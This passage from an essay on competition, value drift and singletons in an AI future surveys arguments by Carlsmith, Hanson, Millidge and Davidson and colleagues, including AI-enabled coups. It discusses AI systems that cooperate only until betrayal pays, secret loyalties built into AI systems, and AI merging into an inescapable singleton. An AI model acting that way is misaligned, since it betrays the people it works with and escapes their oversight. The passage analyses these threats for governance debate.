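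The locust would also refuse the treaty, because its goal is to burn galaxies. Carlsmith admits that the example is slightly unfair, since he can pick whichever possible values cause the most trouble. A milder locust, which cared how much it burned but not how soon, might accept half the galaxies in exchange for peace. It is uncertain whether anything like a full locust would ever arise, but Carlsmith sees a general pressure in that direction, because an agent that begins to value power for its own sake may do better than one that keeps stopping to ask what the power is for.

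He also lists more ordinary disadvantages of being good. Good people may refuse to lie or steal, and they may have to protect frail human bodies when their rivals do not. They may lose time by stopping to think about whether a plan will cause suffering. An agent that doesn't care what its successors value can also skip the work of checking them. Free societies have done well over the past century, but he considers that a small sample of the political systems that could exist, the most competitive of which might involve tyranny.

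How much the locusts could take depends partly on whether the first to reach a galaxy can defend it easily. One reader of the talk put the chance of this at perhaps 80 per cent, and so estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose around a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith, who says he is no expert on the physics, is surprised by how confident people are that space wars would favour the defender.

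The obvious protection is to stop anyone from creating locusts, or to stop the locusts from growing. But this might involve limits on reproduction, space travel, technology and weapons, and he finds the prospect frightening. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. The controllers might be totalitarian or incompetent. They might also have what he calls "the vices of guilds and monopolies", crushing newcomers and ending experiment. And such control may be impossible, because it requires enormous foresight and because selection continues inside any large organisation.

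He is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and defeat one another, and any mind that can model itself and the world may be conscious. There might be endless variety, as in an ecosystem. He is less hopeful about beauty and kindness. Evolution made the beautiful gazelle, but missiles are also well suited to their purpose, and he doesn't find them beautiful. Strong creatures might cooperate with each other and still be cruel to the weak.

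A member of the audience suggested that competition rewards goodness, because firms in a market have to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them. An unconscious AI that makes staples could trade profitably with one that makes paperclips, and neither would buy anything a person would care about. Customers who care about hens and mice can protect them only while those customers still have money.

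He concludes that the best futures would probably need considerable limits on competition, at least with locusts, despite the risks.

### Letting values change

Hanson is much more willing to let competition continue. In *The Age of Em* (2016) he describes an economy of emulated human brains that copy themselves until wages fall close to the cost of running an emulation. Dafoe cites the book as an example of value erosion. Hanson expects the emulations to spend most of their time working, but he thinks most of them would find their lives worth living.

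He also argues that values have always changed from one generation to the next. Preventing this would require strong global control over what people's descendants are like. He has warned, too, that large organisations tend to decay with age. When a firm decays, a younger one takes its customers, but a decayed world government would have no competitor to replace it.

Hanson's comparison with the past is less comforting than it seems. People today approve of having different values from their ancestors partly because they judge the change by their own values. Any descendants would presumably do the same, whatever their values were. The people whose values changed in the past also still had children, got lonely and felt pain. Software minds that competed for long enough might not share even these with us. Still, Hanson is right to worry that stopping all further change means trusting whoever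 is in charge when it stops.

In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge credited competition with much of what people value. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single unbeatable species has emerged. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for the others. When one species becomes common, the rest gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage.

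On his account, human values come from the same process. Affection and friendship spread because people who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone, and anger spread because it punishes cheats. Slack mostly lets traits drift at random, and he thinks most of that drift leads to things nobody wants. This contradicts Alexander's view that slack lets a good thing survive until it becomes competitive. Both could be right about different traits, because slack protects traits that will later become useful, such as a half-formed eye, as well as traits that never will.

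Millidge names several conditions for cooperation to evolve, including repeated dealings, memory of past conduct and roughly equal power. Equal power matters most for this dispute. Suppose two traders each earn £3 a week by dealing honestly. If one cheats, that trader gets £5 that week, but from then on both cheat and each earns only £1 a week. Cheating gains £2 once and costs £2 in every later week they trade, so honesty pays as long as there is at least an even chance each week that they will meet again.

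If one trader is so strong that the other's revenge costs him only 20p a week, he will be honest only when they have at least a 91 per cent chance of meeting again. A hen cannot take revenge on a farmer at all, so he doesn't have this reason to be kind to her, however often they meet.

In the discussion of the talk, Millidge agreed that competition does not always produce goodness, and that AI systems might cooperate without including people. One reader replied that competition had produced kindness mainly among humans of similar power, and that what humans have done to other species "is not encouraging". Some people do protect animals that can do nothing for them in return, but the argument from repeated dealings does not predict this. People who rely on similar kindness from an AI would need it to care about them for some other reason.

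Another commenter distinguished valuing a friend for his own sake from helping him because it is useful. Evolution gave people real affection, perhaps because their ancestors could not calculate when loyalty would benefit them. An AI that could might cooperate for centuries, then betray its partner as soon as betrayal became the better option. Millidge had raised a similar possibility in the talk, without predicting it. He said that if AI systems could always calculate the best time to cheat, they would still cooperate, and the best time might never come, but they would not have values in the moral philosopher's sense.

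Competition among AI systems might also end in a singleton. Empires have stayed limited in size partly because generals rebel and officials keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself instead of a general and read the copy's thoughts. Millidge therefore thinks AI systems might merge into larger and larger minds, and he does not expect anyone to escape a singleton once it exists. He hopes that a mind formed this way would have to offer values its members could accept. But weak members have little to bargain with, and people might be very weak members. Distance sets some limit, since light takes more than four years to reach Alpha Centauri. A mind that spread between stars would have to trust distant successors, whose values might drift from its own.

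### One AI project or several

Governments may face a smaller version of this choice much sooner. They could merge the leading Western efforts to build AI with broadly human abilities, or leave several projects to compete. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought compared the two options in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024).

A single Western AI project would probably reduce racing among Western developers. The effect on China is less clear. A joint American project might be far enough ahead to slow down, but it might also alarm the Chinese government into speeding up. The effect on security is also unclear, because a single project would be easier to guard but would attract more determined spies.

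In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a merger can greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose five American teams and one Chinese team all have the same range of skill, none knows its own or anyone else's capability, and μ and e are both 1. The chance of disaster is then 83 per cent. If the American teams merge and nothing else changes, it falls to 50 per cent. Two teams would still be racing, however, and the model leaves out what the merged project might do with its power.

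Davidson and Hadshar worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor to check it, would probably work closely with the American government, and might give outsiders less access to its best systems. They are very unsure whether merging projects would be good or bad, but their best guess is that the concentration of power would make it do more harm than good.

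*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson and Hadshar wrote with Lukas Finnveden, explains how they fear AI could help people seize a country. People attempting this usually need help from soldiers and officials, who may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader whose AI soldiers and officials obeyed only him would not face such refusals. The head of an AI project might secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that the army later bought. Or a few senior people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and break into computers until they could take over.

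Having several AI projects would make it harder for anyone to have such an advantage over everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier, and that projects share their best models with other institutions. They also want audits for secret loyalties and rules against misuse, which would be useful however many projects there are.

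More projects also mean more people who might attempt a coup. Suppose the head of any project has a 5 per cent chance of attempting one. With one project and no rival to stop him, he might succeed 80 per cent of the time, which makes the total risk 4 per cent. With five projects, the chance that at least one head makes an attempt is about 23 per cent. The total risk is then lower than with one project only if rivals cut each attempt's chance of success to about 16 per cent or less. Nobody knows the real figures, but rivals with similar systems might plausibly have that effect, though not if all five projects sold secretly compromised systems to the same army.

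### How far a singleton resembles a monopoly

Like a monopolist, a singleton would have slack. It could be kind to hens, strangers and people with no money, but no competitor would force it to be. A bad singleton would be harder to get rid of than a bad monopolist. New technology, a newcomer with a better product or the law can end a firm's monopoly. Apple's phones weakened Microsoft's, and the law broke up AT&T in 1984. A singleton would make the law, and it could forbid research that might create a rival.

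A bad monopolist that lasts 20 years spoils one market for 2 per cent of the next thousand years. A singleton, meaning a single controller of the world, might spoil everything for the full thousand years if nobody could remove it. A small error in its values could therefore do more damage than a large error in a firm's.

Unlike a monopoly, a singleton could not be bought. Alchian and Kessel argued that a monopoly tends to pass to whoever can make the most money from it, which removes some generous owners but also some whose prejudices cost them money. A singleton's founders would not be bought out, so their values might last whether they were good or bad. There is little reason to expect the founders to be unusually kind. A firm will not normally spend more on winning a monopoly than the monopoly is worth, but rivals for control of the world might be willing to spend almost any amount and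 perhaps to fight a war. The contest to found a singleton could therefore be the harshest competition of all, and the competitors might abandon caution before anything else they valued.

A singleton would be safer with elections, because voters could partly replace competitors as a check on it. A world republic could have parties, courts and regions that tried different policies. But AI-enabled coups threaten this protection. If the government did not need human soldiers or taxpayers, it could ignore an election, and people would have no foreign country to flee to or ask for help.

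This gives a reason to postpone the choice, since it is easier to go from many powers to one than from one to many. Yet competition can also have irreversible effects. The next parliament can put back the guards that hinge factories remove, but no later government can restore a galaxy that locusts have burned. Waiting is safe only while people who care about something besides growth still have enough power to act, and in the growth-rate example their share falls every year.

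One member of Carlsmith's audience proposed that everyone agree to ban locusts and otherwise live as they liked. Carlsmith thought this could work if only a narrow range of values caused the trouble. Competition law does something similar on a small scale, forbidding price-fixing but leaving most other decisions to firms. But competition authorities answer to courts and to legislatures that can abolish them. An authority able to find and stop every locust would have to watch everyone and be stronger than any of them, and nobody outside it could hold it to that one task.
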